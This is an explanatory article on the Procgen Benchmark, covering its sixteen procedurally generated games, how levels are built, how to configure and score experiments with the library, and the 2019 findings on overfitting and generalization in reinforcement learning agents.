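# Procgen Benchmark: its design, its software library and the 2019 generalization experiments

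## The sixteen games and how their levels are generated

Procgen Benchmark is a set of 16 small video games for measuring how well computer programs learn to play. Karl Cobbe, Christopher Hesse, Jacob Hilton and John Schulman released it at OpenAI, the San Francisco AI company, in December 2019. The name is short for procedural generation, because an algorithm builds every level from an integer called the seed. The seed determines the level's layout, artwork and objects. The supply of levels is practically unlimited, so a researcher can train a program on some levels and test it on others it has never played.

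The programs, called agents, learn by reinforcement learning. They act in the game, receive numerical rewards and adjust their behaviour to collect more. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, here a neural network that takes in the screen image and outputs a probability for each available action. A timestep is one action and the game's response. An episode is one attempt, normally at one level, that ends when the agent wins, dies or runs out of time. The return is the total reward from one episode, usually averaged over many.

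Most Procgen experiments train the network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO runs the current policy in the game for a while, estimates which actions led to more reward than expected, and makes those actions more probable. It also limits how much one update can change the probabilities, since a single unlucky batch of play could otherwise ruin a decent policy.

OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes overfitting as an agent learning the specifics of its environment instead of a general skill. Such an agent does well on its training levels and badly on held-out levels, which come from the same generator but were not used in training. The generalization gap is the difference between the agent's mean returns on the two sets of levels.

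### From Atari to Procgen

In 2019 the standard test in reinforcement learning was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games. Researchers usually trained an agent on a game and reported its score on that same game. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) objected that agents met near-identical states again and again. An agent that had memorized when to step left could therefore score as well as one that had learned to dodge. Others had tried adding noise to the agent's actions or playing natural video behind the game, but Cobbe and his co-authors considered these remedies superficial.

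*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) gives an idea of how far memory alone can go. It describes a script that ignores the screen and replays the button sequences that have scored highest so far. Given a million timesteps on each of 11 levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, the script averaged 1,904 points. PPO, learning each level from scratch with the same number of timesteps, averaged 1,489.

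Those 11 levels were the test set of a new benchmark, with 47 other Sonic levels for training. Training first on the 47 levels raised PPO's average score on the test levels to 3,128. Human players averaged 7,438 after two hours on the training levels. OpenAI then ran a public contest based on the same idea, and OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) reports a winning score of 4,692 out of a possible 10,000. Cobbe and colleagues later argued that the small number of training levels made it hard for agents to generalize and for researchers to measure progress.

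A generator removes that limit. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game with levels built from seeds, to find out how many training levels an agent needs to generalize. They trained nine agents for 256 million timesteps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode. They then tested each agent, without further learning, on 10,000 episodes of held-out levels. They ran the whole experiment five times, with new training sets each time.

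With 500 training levels, the agents solved 97.9% of the training levels and 70.5% of new ones. By then, each agent had played every training level about 4,000 times. Overfitting was substantial below 4,000 training levels and still detectable at 16,000, where the agents solved 89.2% of training levels and 87.6% of new ones. Using the deeper IMPALA network, which Procgen later used by default, raised the share of new levels solved to 80.3% with the same 500 training levels.

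The number of training levels an agent needs depends heavily on the game. In RandomMazes, a second game from the same study, the agent saw only a patch of the maze around it and had to remember the rest. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap nearly vanished only when the training set reached 64,000. In CoinRun, with the IMPALA network, the gap was already under one percentage point at 8,000 levels. A benchmark made of CoinRun alone would have given a misleading idea of how many levels agents need to generalize. CoinRun became the first of the benchmark's 16 games. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the post that announced the release, makes the broader point that one game is unlikely to represent all the challenges agents face.

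### The games

Four of the games are platformers, in which the player runs and jumps. In **CoinRun**, the player starts at the far left of the level and must get past deadly saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. The coin's fixed position later proved to be a weakness. The coin is the only reward and is worth 10, so the mean return divided by ten is the share of levels solved. The generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the crates, and the kind and position of the obstacles. Scores are not comparable with those from the 2018 version, which painted the player's velocity onto the image. Procgen omits this information, which makes the game considerably harder.

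In **Climber**, the player climbs a series of platforms, collecting stars and avoiding flying monsters, and earns a larger reward for collecting every star. In **Jumper**, a rabbit that can double jump searches an open, cave-like world for a carrot with the help of an on-screen compass. In **Ninja**, the player crosses narrow ledges to reach a mushroom, and can charge a jump over several timesteps to make it stronger and clear bombs with throwing stars.

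Five games are about shooting and dodging. **StarPilot** is a side-scrolling shooter in which the player earns reward by destroying enemies. All enemies aim directly at the player, so an agent that cannot dodge soon dies. A level can contain fast and slow enemies, sturdy stationary turrets, meteors that block the way, and clouds that hide what is behind them. Levels differ in which of these appear and when. An agent that plays a level often enough could therefore memorize when each object appears, though there is no map to memorize as there is in a maze.

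In **BossFight**, the player's small starship fights a large one whose shields drop only at intervals. The large ship's health, its sequence of attacks and the meteors available for cover all vary. In **Plunder**, the player fires cannonballs at pirate ships of the colour shown in a corner of the screen. Each shot takes time off a countdown, and hitting a friendly ship takes off much more. In **Dodgeball**, the player must hit every enemy in a room with a ball and can then walk to a platform for a bonus. Touching a wall ends the episode. In **CaveFlyer**, the player steers a rotating ship through caves to a friendly starship and earns extra reward for shooting targets on the way.

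The maze and grid games test route-finding more than reflexes. In **Maze**, a mouse must reach a piece of cheese for a reward of 10. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) gives the time limit as 500 timesteps. Nothing in the maze is lethal, so an agent fails only by running out of time. *Planning from Pixels in Environments with Combinatorially Hard Search Spaces* (2021) classes the game as forgiving because the mouse can walk back from any wrong turn. Levels vary in layout and size, from 3-by-3 to 25-by-25, with each size equally likely.

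In **Heist**, the agent has to steal a gem locked away in a maze. The locks come in up to three colours and each opens only with a key of the same colour, so the agent has to collect the keys in the right order. The layout, locks and keys change between levels, so it has to work out each time which key it can reach first. The keys it holds appear in the top right corner of the screen, so it doesn't have to remember them.

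**Chaser** is modelled on *Ms. Pac-Man*. The player gathers green orbs in a maze, and three large stars make the enemies edible for a short time. In **Miner**, a robot digs through dirt for diamonds and then heads for an exit. Loosened boulders and diamonds can fall on it.

The last three games don't fit any group. In **BigFish**, the player starts as a small fish and grows by eating smaller ones. Size is measured by width alone, and touching a wider fish ends the episode. The player gets a small reward for each fish eaten and a large one for outgrowing every other fish, for a maximum return of 40. The level has essentially no layout; the generator varies when and where the other fish appear. In **FruitBot**, a robot passes through gaps in walls and should collect fruit but avoid other objects, because the penalty for a wrong object is larger than the reward for a piece of fruit. In **Leaper**,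 which is based on *Frogger*, the player crosses lanes of cars and then a river by hopping from log to log.

### How a level comes about

The generator also picks artwork and backgrounds in every game, from larger pools in some games than in others. Placing walls and platforms at random would mostly produce levels that nobody could finish, so Procgen's games use a few methods to avoid this.

Level generation in Maze, Heist and Chaser starts from Kruskal's algorithm, which Joseph Kruskal published in 1956 for a problem about networks. *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) describes the version for mazes, which begins with every possible wall in place. The algorithm picks a wall at random and removes it only if no route yet connects the two cells on either side. It repeats this step until every cell connects to every other.

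Take nine cells in a 3-by-3 grid, numbered from the top left, with 12 inner walls. Suppose the first wall drawn is the one between cells 1 and 2. It goes, and so do the next two, between 4 and 5 and between 1 and 4. Now the draw falls on the wall between 2 and 5. A route already runs from 2 through 1 and 4 to 5, so this wall stays. Each removal joins two separate groups of cells into one, and turning nine groups into one takes exactly eight removals. Four walls are left, whatever the order of the draw. One possible result is this:

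```
+---+---+---+
| 1   2 | 3 |
+   +---+   +
| 4   5   6 |
+---+   +---+
| 7   8   9 |
+---+---+---+
```

Exactly one route joins any two cells, so the cheese is always reachable. The cell count used here differs from Procgen's own measure of size. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021) counts walls as squares too, so a 3-by-3 grid of cells becomes a 5-by-5 maze. Procgen probably counts the same way, since RandomMazes had the same range of sizes and its walls filled whole squares.

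In Chaser, the generator then removes further walls until no dead ends remain, because a dead end would trap a player pursued by enemies. In Heist, it scatters locks and keys so that the level stays solvable; for instance, it never locks a key behind its own door.

CaveFlyer and Jumper generate their caves with cellular automata. In the usual form of the method, each square of a grid starts at random as rock or open space. Each square then becomes rock if most of its eight neighbours are rock, and open if most are open. Repeating this step a few times produces irregular chambers and passages. Jumper starts from a maze-like pattern instead of a purely random one, and its generator roughens long vertical walls to create ledges that the rabbit can use to climb out of places where it would otherwise be stuck.

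The generators for Climber and Ninja place platforms one after another, each within reach of the one before, so the platforms always form a route. Climber's generator then adds stars and enemies near each platform with fixed probabilities, and skips any enemy that would make the level impossible. Ninja's generator sometimes adds platforms that lead nowhere useful. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in every game are solvable, although they do not guarantee it, and some games have levels with other faults.

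The same seed and the same actions always give the same outcome. Even the choices of Chaser's enemies, which look random, are determined by the seed. An agent can therefore memorize any single level, and the benchmark relies on the number of levels to guard against this.

### What the designers wanted

The games were designed first for diversity, so their level generators have as much freedom as a playable game allows. The games also run fast enough to make training on such varied levels practical. A standard training run lasts 200 million timesteps, which would take about five months at the 15 steps a second meant for human players. On one processor core, the games run at thousands of steps a second, including the time to draw the images.

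All 16 games also share one interface. The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. Researchers can therefore use one network design and one training program for all the games, and have no reason to tailor the method to each one.

The designers also kept the demands on exploration and memory small. Ordinary PPO finds enough reward to learn from without exploration bonuses, and networks that carry information from one timestep to the next do about as well as networks that see only the current image. So when an agent does well on its training levels and badly on held-out ones, a lack of memory is an unlikely explanation. The standard games therefore test memory and exploration very little, and the designers added separate modes for those.

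### Easy, hard and the special modes

Every game has an easy and a hard mode. These names describe the full range of levels that the generator can produce in each mode, and single levels vary widely in difficulty. A Maze level in hard mode, the default, may be a 3-by-3 maze that takes a few moves. Such a spread can arise as it did in the 2018 CoinRun generator, which first drew a difficulty from 1 to 3 for each level, then used it to set the number and size of the sections and the frequency of obstacles. Cobbe and colleagues considered the spread useful because an agent can learn on the simpler levels what it needs for the others.

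Scores from easy and hard mode are not comparable. In StarPilot, for example, the reference score for near-optimal play is 64 in easy mode and 35 in hard mode. Cobbe and colleagues also trained policies with the image blanked out to measure how much reward an agent can get without seeing the game. In Maze, the blind policy averaged about 5 in easy mode, finding the cheese in roughly half the levels, and about 4 in hard mode. Easy mode exists mainly to save computing, since training takes about an eighth of the resources that hard mode needs.

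Exploration mode replaces the benchmark's many levels with a single level for each of eight games: CoinRun, CaveFlyer, Leaper, Jumper, Maze, Heist, Climber and Ninja. Each level was chosen by hand from the hard distribution. An agent acting at random on these levels almost never finds a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. PPO's mean return after 200 million timesteps was 0 in all eight games. The same games are learnable with many levels, presumably because some of those levels are simple enough to solve by luck. Because it uses only one level per game, exploration mode measures how persistently an agent searches and doesn't measure generalization.

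Memory mode enlarges the world and hides more of it. In Dodgeball, Miner, Maze and Heist, the agent sees only a small patch around itself. In CaveFlyer and Jumper, the generator stops pruning passages that do not lead to the goal, so the agent has to remember which ones it has tried. Cobbe and colleagues say six games have this mode but name seven, these six and CoinRun. CoinRun was probably listed by mistake. They describe no change to it apart from the larger world, and EnvPool's *Procgen*, the documentation of a package built on version 0.10.7 of the Procgen library, lists memory tasks for the other six games but not for CoinRun.

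## Setting up and scoring an experiment

A researcher makes most of the choices in a Procgen experiment when creating a game, including which levels it may use, which mode it runs in, and how many copies run at once. The library is a Python package installed with `pip install procgen`. The command `python -m procgen.interactive --env-name coinrun` opens a window where a person can play CoinRun. Playing a game this way is a quick way to become familiar with it before training on it.

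### Creating a game

Procgen works with Gym, OpenAI's standard interface between a learning program and its task. This program plays one episode of CoinRun with random actions:

```python
import gym

env = gym.make("procgen:procgen-coinrun-v0")
obs = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    obs, reward, done, info = env.step(env.action_space.sample())
```

Calling `reset` returns the first image. Each call to `step` carries out one action and returns the next image, the reward, a flag that is true when the episode ends, and a dictionary of further information. A program cannot abandon an episode, because Procgen does not allow calls to `reset` before the episode ends.

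PPO learns from many games at once, and a second interface, gym3, handles them as a group. `ProcgenGym3Env(num=64, env_name="coinrun")` creates 64 copies of CoinRun. The program passes 64 actions to `act`, and `observe` returns 64 rewards, 64 images and 64 flags. Each copy moves on to its next level automatically, so the flags mark the first timestep of an episode. In their introduction, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *gym3*, the developers advise most users outside OpenAI to stay with Gym. Procgen's native interface, though, is gym3, and the Gym version is an adapter on top of it.

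Procgen environments reset automatically, so the next level has already loaded by the time the program receives the signal that an episode is over. This makes it slightly awkward to log which levels an agent has played. The `info` dictionary therefore includes `prev_level_seed` and `prev_level_complete`, which refer to the previous timestep, according to the release notes on the website of Safety CLI, a software security company. Logging the seeds is an easy way to confirm that an agent trained only on the intended levels.

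### Choosing the levels

Three options determine the levels. `num_levels` is the number of different levels, `start_level` is the lowest seed, and `distribution_mode` selects easy, hard or one of the special modes. The following lines create a training environment with levels 0 to 199 in easy mode, and a test environment with the full distribution:

```python
from procgen import ProcgenGym3Env

train_env = ProcgenGym3Env(num=64, env_name="coinrun",
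                           start_level=0, num_levels=200,
                           distribution_mode="easy")

test_env = ProcgenGym3Env(num=64, env_name="coinrun",
                          start_level=0, num_levels=0,
                          distribution_mode="easy")
```

By default, `num_levels` is 0, which means unlimited levels, so there is no split between training and held-out levels unless the researcher specifies one. The default difficulty is hard. Leaving `distribution_mode` out of the second call would therefore be an easy mistake to miss. The agent would train on easy levels and be tested on hard ones, and part of the drop in return would be due to the change in difficulty rather than overfitting.

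The full distribution includes the 200 training levels, but a test episode will almost never use one. According to a reply in *Do evalution levels appear in training phase?*, a forum thread from a 2020 competition, each game has 2^32 levels, which would make the chance of drawing a training level about one in 21 million per episode.

A researcher who wants no overlap between training and test levels can test on a separate range of seeds, for example with `start_level=1000` and `num_levels=1000`. Every agent is then tested on the same 1,000 levels, so no agent can benefit from a lucky draw. But a small range may be easier or harder than the game as a whole.

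The set of levels is fixed when the game is created. In the thread *Selecting seeds during training*, a contestant who wanted to choose each next level expected to have to close and recreate the game every time. OpenAI's *gym3 For gym Users* suggests the same workaround for resets, because gym3 has no standard reset command.

With `use_sequential_levels=True`, an agent that finishes a level continues to another in the same episode. The new level's seed is derived from the previous level's seed. Adding `num_levels=1` produces a single fixed series of levels, much like an Atari game, and one of the 2019 experiments used such a series. The return includes rewards from all the levels the agent reaches, so a CoinRun score can exceed 10 and the usual scoring constants no longer apply.

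Other options change the images by replacing the backgrounds with black, limiting the artwork to one theme, or drawing objects as single-coloured rectangles. In some games, `paint_vel_info=True` paints the player's velocity onto the image, as the 2018 version of CoinRun did. These options help researchers find out what an agent relies on, but a score obtained with any of them is for a different task from the standard one.

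### The two standard protocols

Cobbe and colleagues recommend one protocol for hard mode and another, which takes less compute, for easy mode. Either protocol can measure sample efficiency or generalization. To measure sample efficiency, the agent is trained and scored on the full distribution of levels. To measure generalization, it is trained on a fixed set of levels and tested on the full distribution.

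| Mode | What the run measures | Training levels | Timesteps | GPU-hours per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Sample efficiency | Unlimited | 200 million | About 24 |
| Hard | Generalization | 500 | 200 million | About 24 |
| Easy | Sample efficiency | Unlimited | 25 million | About 3 |
| Easy | Generalization | 200 | 25 million | About 3 |

A GPU-hour is one hour of computing on one graphics processor, which does the neural network's calculations. A hard-mode run also takes about 60 hours of computing time on an ordinary processor core. Cobbe and colleagues call 200 million timesteps an arbitrary choice, but it follows the custom in Atari research. They chose 500 levels because generalization begins to appear around there.

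Training on all 16 games three times each, to see how much results vary between runs, takes 16 × 3 × 24 = 1,152 GPU-hours in hard mode, or 48 days on a single GPU. Easy mode takes 144 GPU-hours, or six days. Sample efficiency and generalization need separate training runs, so measuring both doubles these totals. Comparing a new method with a baseline doubles them again, unless the researcher can reuse someone else's baseline scores.

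OpenAI's training code tests the agent while it trains. The hard generalization run uses eight worker processes, four to train on the 500 levels and four to test. The easy version uses one of each. The 500 levels are seeds 0 to 499 in every run, so the spread between repeated runs does not show how much a result depends on the choice of levels. To measure that, a researcher has to repeat the training on another set, for example with `--start_level 1000`.

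### PPO settings

In hard mode, four workers each run 64 copies of the game for 256 timesteps before each PPO update, so each update uses 4 × 64 × 256 = 65,536 timesteps. A run of 200 million timesteps has about 3,050 updates. Easy mode uses one worker, so each update uses 16,384 timesteps, and a run of 25 million timesteps has about 1,530 updates.

In each update, PPO splits the data into eight parts and goes through them three times, adjusting the network after each part. That makes 24 adjustments per update and about 73,000 in a hard run. The optimizer, which turns errors into changes to the network, is Adam with a learning rate of 0.0005.

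The simplest command in OpenAI's training code, `python -m train_procgen.train --env_name starpilot`, uses hard mode but starts only one worker, so each update has a quarter of the data used in the published runs. The command for the published setup starts with `mpiexec -np 4`, which launches four workers.

Each timestep of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor, 0.999. At the start of a Maze level, cheese that the mouse will reach after 500 timesteps still counts for 61% of its full value. With a factor of 0.99, it would count for less than 1%, and the agent would gain little by taking a long route.

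A second factor, lambda, is 0.95. It controls how much PPO relies on the rewards that followed an action versus the network's forecast of future reward. The clipping range of 0.2 removes the incentive to make an action more than about 20% more or less probable in one update. A small bonus, with a weight of 0.01, favours policies that keep some randomness in their actions.

PPO also rescales the rewards during training so that one learning rate works for games with very different scores. The reported return must use the game's original rewards, because scores logged from the rescaled rewards can't be compared with other results.

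The baseline agent receives only the current image. Cobbe and colleagues also tried giving it the last four images, which changed little in most games. They also tried adding a memory component called an LSTM, which helped in Jumper but made training unstable in Leaper and Ninja.

### Normalized return

A return of 10 is perfect in CoinRun and poor in BigFish, where the maximum is 40. To combine the games into one score, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each return *R* with two constants:

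```
normalized return = (R - Rmin) / (Rmax - Rmin)
```

Rmin is the return of a blind policy, one trained with the image blanked out. Such a policy can still learn useful habits, so Rmin differs from the return of random play. Rmax is the best possible return or an estimate of it. The constants are:

| Game | Easy Rmin | Easy Rmax | Hard Rmin | Hard Rmax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BigFish | 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
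| BossFight | 0.5 | 13 | 0.5 | 13 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.5 | 12 | 2 | 13.4 |
| Chaser | 0.5 | 13 | 0.5 | 14.2 |
| Climber | 2 | 12.6 | 1 | 12.6 |
| CoinRun | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 19 | 1.5 | 19 |
| FruitBot | -1.5 | 32.4 | -0.5 | 27.2 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Jumper | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Leaper | 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Maze | 5 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Miner | 1.5 | 13 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Ninja | 3.5 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
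| Plunder | 4.5 | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| StarPilot | 2.5 | 64 | 1.5 | 35 |

An agent with an average return of 18.25 in StarPilot has a normalized return of (18.25 - 1.5) / (35 - 1.5) = 0.50 in hard mode and (18.25 - 2.5) / (64 - 2.5) = 0.26 in easy mode. Using the constants for the wrong mode would nearly double or halve the score. In CoinRun, an agent that solves 80% of the levels has an average return of 8 and a normalized return of (8 - 5) / (10 - 5) = 0.6. The minimum in this formula is 5 because a policy that receives no observations solves half the levels.

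The generalization gap is normalized in the same way, except that Rmin cancels out in the numerator. If a CoinRun agent averages 10 on its training levels and 8 on held-out ones, the gap is 2 points, or 2 / 5 = 0.4 after normalization.

Rmax is more certain in some games than in others. In 11 games, the maximum follows directly from the rules. For CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, Cobbe and colleagues generated many levels and averaged the highest reward available in each level. StarPilot and FruitBot have no obvious practical maximum, so they trained PPO on these games for 8 billion timesteps, 40 times the usual length, with batches eight times larger. They judged the resulting play to be very close to optimal, but a better agent could still score slightly above 1 in those two games.

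In Jumper, even a perfect agent has an average normalized return below 1. Because of a bug, the player starts on top of an obstacle or the carrot in about 7% of levels, and the episode ends after one action, nearly always without reward. An agent that plays the other levels perfectly averages about 9.3 across all levels, which is a normalized return of 0.92 in hard mode.

The score for the whole benchmark is the mean of the 16 normalized returns. Atari researchers often report the median instead, because a few games with very high scores can dominate a mean. Cobbe and colleagues considered this unnecessary for Procgen, since they had designed the games to be of similar difficulty and nearly all normalized returns lie between 0 and 1. They also found that the mean gives a better signal. With 16 games, the median depends only on the two middle scores, so an agent could improve greatly at its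 best and worst games without changing the median.

### Why the games run fast

The games are C++ programs that draw their images with Qt, a graphics toolkit. The build process compiles them into a shared library, a file of machine code that Python can load and call. Python only sends actions and receives images, while the C++ code moves the enemies and draws the walls. The images are small, and the games don't need a GPU, which leaves it free for the neural network.

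OpenAI states that Procgen can run more than four times as fast as Gym Retro, its earlier package for training agents on old console games. At this speed, the network becomes the main use of computing time. A run of 200 million timesteps in 24 GPU-hours averages about 2,300 timesteps per second of GPU time, and a single processor core can run a game at a similar rate.

The C++ code is fairly easy to change. The code specific to one game is often under 300 lines, and a researcher can start a new game by copying the file for BigFish. A program can also use gym3 to save the exact state of a game and return to it later, for example to try several actions from the same position.

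### The library in 2026

The library's latest version, 0.10.7, dates from January 2022. It supports Python 3.7 to 3.10 and depends on the old Gym package. OpenAI describes the library as in maintenance and leaves known bugs in place, including the one in Jumper, so that new results remain comparable with published ones. It advises researchers to pin the version in their projects with `procgen==0.10.7`. The separate training code is archived and supports only Python 3.7.

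To use the games with newer versions of Python, users can install a copy of the package under another name. The documentation of the MOSAIC platform specifies `procgen` for Python 3.10 and `procgen-mirror` for 3.11 and later. Another option is a port to Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym, which PyPI's *Procgen Gymnasium* describes. The port requires Python 3.13 or later and does not support macOS. Its C++ game code is unchanged, but `step` now returns five values instead of four, because Gymnasium distinguishes between an episode that ended in the game and one that was cut off. Older training programs therefore need a small correction.

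EnvPool, a package for running many games in parallel, includes its own build of Procgen 0.10.7. Its task names contain the mode, as in `CoinrunEasy-v0`, which makes it harder to use hard mode by accident. Its developers have not tested the `use_sequential_levels` option and do not promise that it behaves as it does in the original Procgen.

TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, also supports the games, but it needs the `procgen` package installed and so doesn't solve the Python problem by itself. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.libs.procgen* warns that the random seed must be set when the game is created, since setting it later doesn't work reliably. With any package, it is worth comparing a few levels with the original before comparing scores.

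Download counts are a poor guide to how many people still use Procgen. ecosyste.ms recorded 173,852 downloads in the month to late December 2025 and 13,707 in the month to early May 2026, with no new version released in between. Automated installs probably explain much of the difference, since a test server that reinstalls the package before every job can add thousands of downloads without adding any users. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls such counts "highly inaccurate" and lists mirrors and scripts among the causes.

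Other signs of adoption are easier to interpret. OpenAI's reinforcement learning team had already made Procgen its standard research platform when the benchmark was released. In 2020, the contest platform AIcrowd ran a competition in connection with NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, using the 16 games and four secret ones. By 2026, ecosyste.ms listed 52 public code repositories that depend on the package.

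## What the 2019 experiments found

Cobbe and colleagues released the benchmark in 2019 with experiments on all 16 games. Unless they say otherwise, they trained with PPO in hard mode for 200 million timesteps. They published most results as plots, so exact scores come mainly from later researchers who reran PPO as a baseline. The best source for the original runs is *train-procgen*, OpenAI's archived training code, which has result folders for the standard protocols.

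### How many levels an agent needs

For each game, Cobbe and colleagues built training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, trained an agent on each set and tested it on held-out levels. They ran each experiment four times. Every agent trained for 200 million timesteps, so an agent with fewer levels played each one more often. A Maze episode lasts at most 500 timesteps, so each agent played at least 400,000 episodes of that game. This is an average of at least 4,000 episodes per level with 100 levels and at least four with 100,000.

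In almost every game, the agents overfitted strongly to the small training sets. Closing the generalization gap took as many as 10,000 levels. OpenAI's post announcing the benchmark gives a much lower figure of 500 to 1,000 levels before agents can generalize. The figures differ because training begins to help agents on new levels at around 500 levels, but they still play the familiar ones much better. That gap may not close until the training set is ten or twenty times larger.

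Training on more levels also helps when an agent can train further on the new levels. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) trained PPO agents on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 CoinRun levels, then for another 2 million timesteps on each of 20 held-out levels. Agents that started with more levels did better both before and after the additional training.

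The number of training levels required depends on the training method as well as the game. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, tested mixreg, which blends pairs of images from the agent's experience and also blends the matching training signals. With mixreg, PPO needed fewer training levels to reach the same return on held-out levels.

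### Why training returns rose

In many games, the return on the training levels rose once the training set passed a certain size. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, training performance usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues had already seen such a rise in 2018 in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with coins scattered over many platforms, after training each agent for 2 billion timesteps.

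They attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which easy levels prepare the agent for hard ones even though nobody has put the levels in order. Small training sets contain easy levels too, and even 100 Maze levels should include several of the smallest mazes. But an agent can memorize the routes through a few small mazes, and those routes are useless in a large one. With hundreds of small mazes, it does better to learn how to follow a passage to the cheese, which also helps in the larger mazes of the training set.

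The experiment does not isolate this cause, because adding levels also adds artwork and layouts and makes each level appear less often. Any of these changes could discourage memorization. A sharper test would keep the number of levels constant and vary only the share of easy ones.

Training performance does not always rise as the training set grows. In the 2018 CoinRun study, the share of training levels solved fell as the training sets grew from 500 to 16,000 levels. Those agents could already solve nearly all of the 500 levels, so they had little room to improve. A rise is more likely in games where agents fail to master even a small set.

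Later research on the choice of levels offers indirect support. In *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), the agent returns more often to levels where its predictions of future reward were far off. Large errors tend to occur on levels at the edge of its ability, because it correctly expects success on levels it has mastered and failure on levels far too hard for it. The method also favours levels the agent has not played recently, since old error estimates become unreliable. It significantly improved generalization in 10 of the 16 games, and the most useful levels changed during training.

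*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that the method raised test return by an average of 28% in easy mode and 35% in hard mode, compared with choosing levels uniformly at random. This shows that the order in which an agent trains on levels matters. But both approaches used the same number of training levels, so the comparison cannot show that larger sets help because they supply a better order.

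### A fixed sequence of levels

To imitate Atari training, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels in easy mode. Every episode began with the first level and continued until the agent failed. They then tested the agents under the same rules, but on randomly chosen sequences of levels.

In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels of the training sequence, though they rarely got past the twentieth. Their training curves showed steady progress, but they did very badly on random sequences. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

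This experiment fixes the order of the levels, but the agent also sees only about 20 of them and plays the first few far more often than the rest. Agents had overfitted strongly with 100 levels in random order, so the small number of levels may be enough to explain the failure. The result supports the objection to Atari scores, but it does not prove that any particular Atari agent merely memorized its game.

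### The 500-level baseline

Repeating the level-count experiment for every new method would take too much computation, so the standard protocol uses a single set of 500 training levels. Cobbe and colleagues ran a baseline under this protocol three times and found heavy overfitting in most games. In some of the others, the gap between training and test scores was small only because the agents played badly on both sets of levels.

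*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact PPO returns for all 16 games in easy mode, after 25 million timesteps. The last three columns of this table convert them with the easy-mode constants:

| Game | Training return | Held-out return | Normalized training | Normalized held-out | Normalized gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maze | 9.9 | 5.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
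| Heist | 8.8 | 2.7 | 0.82 | -0.12 | 0.94 |
| Jumper | 8.9 | 5.4 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Ninja | 9.6 | 6.5 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Dodgeball | 10.8 | 3.3 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Miner | 12.7 | 8.4 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Climber | 10.2 | 6.3 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| BigFish | 18.1 | 4.3 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| CaveFlyer | 7.8 | 5.5 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| CoinRun | 10.0 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
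| StarPilot | 44.7 | 36.1 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Plunder | 8.9 | 6.1 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| BossFight | 10.3 | 9.1 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| FruitBot | 31.5 | 28.5 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Chaser | 8.0 | 6.9 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Leaper | 7.1 | 6.5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The mean normalized return is 0.73 on the training levels and 0.38 on held-out ones. In Maze, the agents find the cheese in 99% of the training mazes but in only about half of the held-out ones, the same rate as a blind policy.

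FruitBot and Plunder have almost the same gap, but the FruitBot agents play nearly perfectly on the training levels and score only slightly lower on new ones, while the Plunder agents have learned little that works on either set. Agents can play Plunder much better than this. IDAAC, a later method that uses separate networks to choose actions and to forecast rewards, averages 24.6 on training levels and 23.3 on held-out ones.

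Hard-mode scores vary a good deal between papers. *Local Feature Swapping* and *Learning Curricula* both report PPO test returns after 200 million timesteps, and in both, PPO scores below the blind policy in Maze and Heist. But *Local Feature Swapping* reports an average return of 1.7 in BigFish and 6.9 in CoinRun, while *Learning Curricula* reports 9.7 and 4.5. A PPO baseline copied from another paper can therefore make a new method look much better or worse than it is.

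### Larger networks

Cobbe and colleagues also compared four networks on sample efficiency and generalization, with three runs each. Three were versions of the IMPALA network, which has 15 convolutional layers that scan the image for patterns. They had one, two and four times the standard number of channels, which are roughly the different patterns a layer can detect. The fourth, Nature-CNN, is an older network from Atari research and has three convolutional layers.

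When the researchers multiplied the number of channels by *k*, they divided the learning rate by the square root of *k*, so the widest network used half the standard learning rate. They kept all other settings the same after finding no clear gains from changing the batch size or the number of passes through the data.

Wider networks did better on both measures, though some games benefited more than others. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to learn. A poor Procgen score may therefore be due to a network that is too small rather than a weak training method. Wider networks can still benefit from other remedies, as Wang and colleagues found that mixreg improved generalization at all three widths.

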